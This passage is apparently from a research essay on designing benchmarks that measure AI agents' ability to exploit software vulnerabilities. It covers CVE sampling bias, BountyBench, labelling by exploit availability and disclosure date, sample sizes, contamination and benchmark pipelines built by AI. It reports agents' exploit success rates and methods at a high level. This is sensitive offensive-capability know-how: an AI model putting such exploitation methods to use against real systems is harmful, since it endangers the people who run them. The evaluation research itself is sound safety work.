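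Quotas don't correct for the CVEs that drop out later. If a builder draws a difficult SQL injection, can't rebuild it and takes another, the benchmark will have the right number of SQL injections, but they will be easier than average. Opinion pollsters have a similar problem with people who don't answer.

Benchmark builders should publish every CVE they sampled, including those they excluded, and give the reason for each exclusion. The reasons matter because some exclusions bias the score more than others. A flaw excluded because it triggers only occasionally was probably hard to exploit, while a deleted repository is little evidence of difficulty.

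The counts also let readers put limits on the true success rate. Nguyen and colleagues rebuilt 60 of the 110 CVEs they drew at random from their pool. An agent that exploited 54 of those 60 would score 90%. Its success rate on all 110 could be from 49%, if it failed on the other 50, to 95%, if it exploited them all.

Several teams already publish some of these numbers. Wang et al. found 403 candidate flaws in Chrome's V8 engine and kept 185. He et al. report the composition of their 200 CVEs, so readers can tell that the web and non-web groups in their test weren't comparable. Keeping such records takes little work because benchmark builders already know which CVEs they tried.

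### Choosing by payment in BountyBench

Zhang and colleagues used bug bounties as a sign of importance. They chose flaws that had earned a bounty in open-source projects, so the project had confirmed that each flaw was real and worth paying for. The awards range from $10 to $30,485.

The result is broader than CVE-Bench in some ways. It covers 27 CWEs and includes software libraries as well as web servers. It also spans nine of the ten categories in the OWASP Top 10, a well-known list of web application risks. However, 31 of the 40 flaws fall into three of these categories, and the other six have one to three flaws each.

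About 30 of the 40 flaws are in tools for AI, machine learning or data science, probably because huntr, one of the bounty sites the researchers used, concentrates on such software. Payment may be a good sign that a flaw matters to a project, but selecting flaws by payment limits the sample to software that bounty programmes cover.

Payment doesn't remove the bias toward documented flaws either, since every flaw has a public report with steps to reproduce it. Those steps were often incomplete. The researchers had to install each system, fill its database, turn the report into a working exploit and write a patch if the project hadn't supplied one. They also added tests to check that the software still worked after an agent's changes. They estimate that adding a system or task took up to tens of hours, whereas all eight agents' attempts at the exploitation tasks cost only about $384 in total.

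BountyBench also varies difficulty with little extra work by changing how much information agents receive about each flaw. They can receive the full report, the bug class and the report's title, the bug class alone, or nothing. With up to three attempts, the best agent succeeded on 67.5% of tasks with the full report, while the best result without any information was 12.5%. Withholding information can keep a benchmark useful as models improve, but it doesn't add new types of target.

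### Labelling each CVE

A benchmark should label each CVE with at least its bug class, whether it has a public exploit, and when details first became public. The exploit label should include the date of the search, since new exploits can appear later, and whether anyone has run the exploit, since many repositories contain no working code. The disclosure date should be that of the earliest patch, bug report, advisory or exploit, not the CVE record.

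Severity isn't a good substitute for a label of difficulty. In *FORGE*, agents triggered about 68% of flaws regardless of their CVSS band.

*MobileCybench* (2026), which tests whether agents can find vulnerabilities in mobile apps, shows how dates can change how a result is interpreted. It compares the publication date of every known CVE in its apps with the training cutoffs of five agents. GLM-5.2's developer gives no cutoff, so the researchers used the test date, the most cautious choice available.

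One of the flaws that an agent triggered, in the file-sharing program ownCloud, had been public for more than two years before GPT-5.6 Sol's cutoff, so the researchers count it as building an exploit, not discovering a vulnerability. In BountyBench, agents found $9,700 worth of flaws without being told about them, and the benchmark's dates show that $7,920 of that was for flaws disclosed after the model's cutoff.

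Builders should also publish whether each agent solved each CVE. Other researchers can then regroup the results or combine them with those of another benchmark. The breakdown of AXE's successes by type of attack was possible only because Sajadi and colleagues listed the CVEs it solved.

### What a report could look like

The table shows results for an invented 40-task benchmark. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true success rates compatible with the result.

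| Bug class | Public exploit | First public | Tasks | Solved | Plausible true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | Yes | Before cutoff | 14 | 13 | 66% to 100% |
| Web | Yes | After cutoff | 4 | 3 | 19% to 99% |
| Web | No | Before cutoff | 8 | 6 | 35% to 97% |
| Web | No | After cutoff | 4 | 2 | 7% to 93% |
| Other | Yes | Before cutoff | 4 | 2 | 7% to 93% |
| Other | Yes | After cutoff | 1 | 0 | 0% to 98% |
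| Other | No | Before cutoff | 3 | 1 | 1% to 91% |
| Other | No | After cutoff | 2 | 0 | 0% to 84% |
| **Total** | | | **40** | **27** | **51% to 81%** |

The agent's headline score is 68%, based on solving 24 of the 30 web tasks (80%) and 3 of the 10 others (30%). Reweighting to a population with 45% web bugs would lower the score to about 53%. The report should name that population and give the source of its proportions, so that readers can substitute their own.

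Only the first row gives a reasonably clear result, and it covers old web bugs with public exploits, where recall is hardest to rule out. The newer bugs without a public exploit would be the best evidence of skill, but there are only six. The agent solved two of them, so its true success rate for that group could be anywhere from 4% to 78%.

Real benchmarks have the same problem. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* commendably reports KEX-bench results by operating system, attack type, and whether the agent had a PoC, but each group has only 4 to 25 tasks.

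### How many CVEs would be enough?

If the true success rate is near 50%, estimating it to within about 20 percentage points takes roughly 24 CVEs, and estimating it to within 10 points takes about 96. The eight groups in the example would therefore need about 190 CVEs in total for the 20-point margin and 770 for the 10-point margin. Splitting the bugs into four classes instead of two would double both totals.

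A study would need about 39 CVEs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 50% and 80%, so even a simple comparison needs more than 40 tasks. A 40-task benchmark should therefore report each label separately (for example, 20 CVEs with a public exploit and 20 without) and leave finer comparisons to researchers who can combine several data sets. Separate totals can't show which label caused a difference, but splitting 40 tasks across eight combinations of labels would leave too few in each to compare.

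Repeated runs cannot replace a larger set of CVEs. In KEX-bench, GPT-5.4 with a PoC solved 12 of 25 Linux tasks, then 10, 10, 8, 10 and 13 in five more runs. The five later runs averaged 41%. Chance variation between runs gives a range of 32% to 50%, and allowing for the choice of tasks gives 29% to 53%. More runs would narrow the first range much more than the second.

A large benchmark can still leave most of the groups empty if its CVEs all come from the same kind of source. *CyberGym* (2025) argues that benchmarks with up to 200 tasks can give unstable results, and it has 1,507. But most of its tasks involve memory errors, and each has a saved input that triggers the flaw.

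Large tests of hard targets are also expensive. ExploitGym's tasks cost an average of $34.55 each with GPT-5.5, or about $31,000 for one attempt at all 898 tasks.

### Keeping some CVEs new

Each new model makes a fixed benchmark less useful for testing recall. The vulnerabilities in CVE-Bench are from after GPT-4o's training cutoff, but probably not after the cutoffs of current models.

Luo and colleagues keep adding tasks to their benchmark and compare each model's results on CVEs from before and after that model's release. The release date is a safer dividing line than the stated training cutoff, which may be wrong. Nearly every model did worse on the newer CVEs, although the tasks involve repairing flaws rather than exploiting them.

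The researchers attribute the drop mainly to the models' familiarity with the older projects. One model, Qwen3-Coder, made its first successful edit after an average of 6.4 steps on older CVEs and 10.3 on newer ones. Familiarity with a program's code could also help a model exploit it, even if the model had never seen an exploit.

Replacing the tasks makes scores from different years hard to compare, because the new tasks may be easier or harder. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) suggests combining a stable set of tasks, for comparisons over time, with a changing set drawn from recent CVEs and contests. It also considers testing agents on live systems, which would keep the targets current but could damage those systems and make the results hard to reproduce.

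### Finding bugs with no public exploit

Searching for CVEs without a public exploit takes the least work of the ways to build this part of a benchmark, but the search may miss an existing exploit, and someone may publish one later. Three other approaches give more control.

Researchers can use flaws they have found themselves. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in five nonpublic software environments. The flaws included some that the researchers had reported privately and the developers had not yet patched. For comparison, the study also used 209 disclosed vulnerabilities and cryptographic challenges.

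Results varied a lot between systems. Agents scored higher on repair than on attack in two of the private environments and lower in the other three, so five environments are too few for a reliable average. Private tests are also harder for outsiders to check than public ones.

Builders can also insert flaws into existing programs. *CWE-bench* (2026) does this for 250 auditing and repair tasks, some of which transplant real CVEs into different programs. It covers 185 CWEs, compared with 74 in Luo and colleagues' benchmark. Inserting flaws makes it much easier to fill rare classes, but an inserted flaw may be easier or harder to find than one a programmer made by accident. *CWE-bench* also doesn't measure exploitation, and only 100 of its tasks have been released.

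The third option is to have agents look for unknown flaws in current products. FrontierCyber does this. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of FrontierCyber's 197 challenges. Irregular estimates each challenge's difficulty beforehand and adjusts the estimate after seeing how models attack the challenge. Irregular also has to report new flaws to vendors and withhold the details while systems may still be vulnerable.

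Even this method doesn't exclude all public information. In one challenge, GPT-5.6 Sol found a fix that developers had added to a program's public source code 55 minutes before the test began. It used the fix to locate the flaw in the installed version and had a working attack about four hours after starting, which is impressive even with that clue.

### What virtual machines add

Containers exclude many types of target, but virtual machines can bring some of them back. In Nguyen and colleagues' system, NICE, a text file called a recipe specifies the operating system, exact software versions and attack steps for each vulnerable set-up. NICE then builds the virtual machines, runs the attack and checks for a result such as administrator access, a particular file or certain text on the screen.

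Its recipe for Heartbleed, a flaw that leaks a server's memory, uses three machines. One sends the server a secret, another attacks the server, and the check succeeds if the secret appears in the leaked data.

NICE also makes old environments less likely to stop working, because it uses the Nix package system, which keeps records of old software versions. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study in which 99.5% of Nix packages could still be rebuilt more than five years later. Their archive includes a CVE from 2000.

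The archive's few kernel and graphical targets show that NICE can handle such targets, but not how often it would succeed. The test of its automated pipeline covered 110 CVEs, none of them in kernel or system software. The researchers checked 12 of the 60 successes by hand and found no false ones, although a few of the pipeline's tests passed at first and then failed when run elsewhere.

NICE relaxes the restriction on platforms but still covers only documented CVEs, because it relies on published exploits. A benchmark built this way could include more kernel flaws and still be unable to distinguish a model's skill from its recall of those exploits. It would also omit flaws in Windows and any that need special hardware.

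Benchmarks can also use virtual machines that run Windows. KEX-bench includes 20 hand-built tasks based on Windows kernel CVEs and uses a second virtual machine to inspect the one under attack. The best agent solved only one of the 20 without a PoC.

### When an AI builds the benchmark

Automated pipelines make larger and more current benchmarks practical, but they may select the CVEs that AI agents can already exploit. This risk is greatest when the pipeline must produce a working attack before a CVE is included.

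Ullah and colleagues tested the components of CVE-GENIE on 60 recent CVEs. The system set up the software correctly for 32, wrote valid exploits for 16 of those, and produced an accurate verifier for 15. Half of the CVEs with working software dropped out because the AI couldn't exploit them, but a difficult benchmark needs those CVEs.

In *FORGE*, agents built and deployed applications for 424 of 603 CVEs and triggered the flaw in 96.5% of those applications. Much of that success rate comes from the study's design, so it isn't strong evidence that an AI can attack nearly anything it can build. Claude Sonnet 4.5 both built and attacked the applications, and its instructions were to build them so that the flaw was reachable. The 96.5% also includes flaws that the agents triggered but didn't fully exploit.

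The AI used to build a benchmark can matter as much as the choice of CVEs. When Luo and colleagues ran two pipelines on the same 31 CVEs, CVE-GENIE reproduced 48% and CVE-Factory, which has newer models and a more flexible design, reproduced 90%. A benchmark built with a weak model may therefore contain mostly tasks that are easy for a stronger one. Builders should state which model they used and also test models from other families.

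Benchmark builders can reduce selection by AI if they require the AI only to run the software and trigger the flaw, not to write a full exploit. ExploitGym accepts tasks on this basis, so some of them may be impossible. This doesn't remove the selection completely. Some of ExploitGym's flaws in ordinary programs came without a triggering input, so Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write one, and any flaws the model couldn't trigger presumably dropped out.

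Human experts could also measure the bias by rebuilding a random sample of the CVEs that a pipeline failed to rebuild, then comparing agents' success on those with their success on the CVEs it did rebuild. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a failed attempt often leaves a useful draft, which the experts could start from. At CVE-Bench's rate of 5 to 24 hours each, rebuilding 20 of the 50 CVEs that NICE's pipeline failed to reproduce would take between 100 and 480 hours. A sample of 20 would reveal only a large difference, but a large difference would most change how people read the scores.
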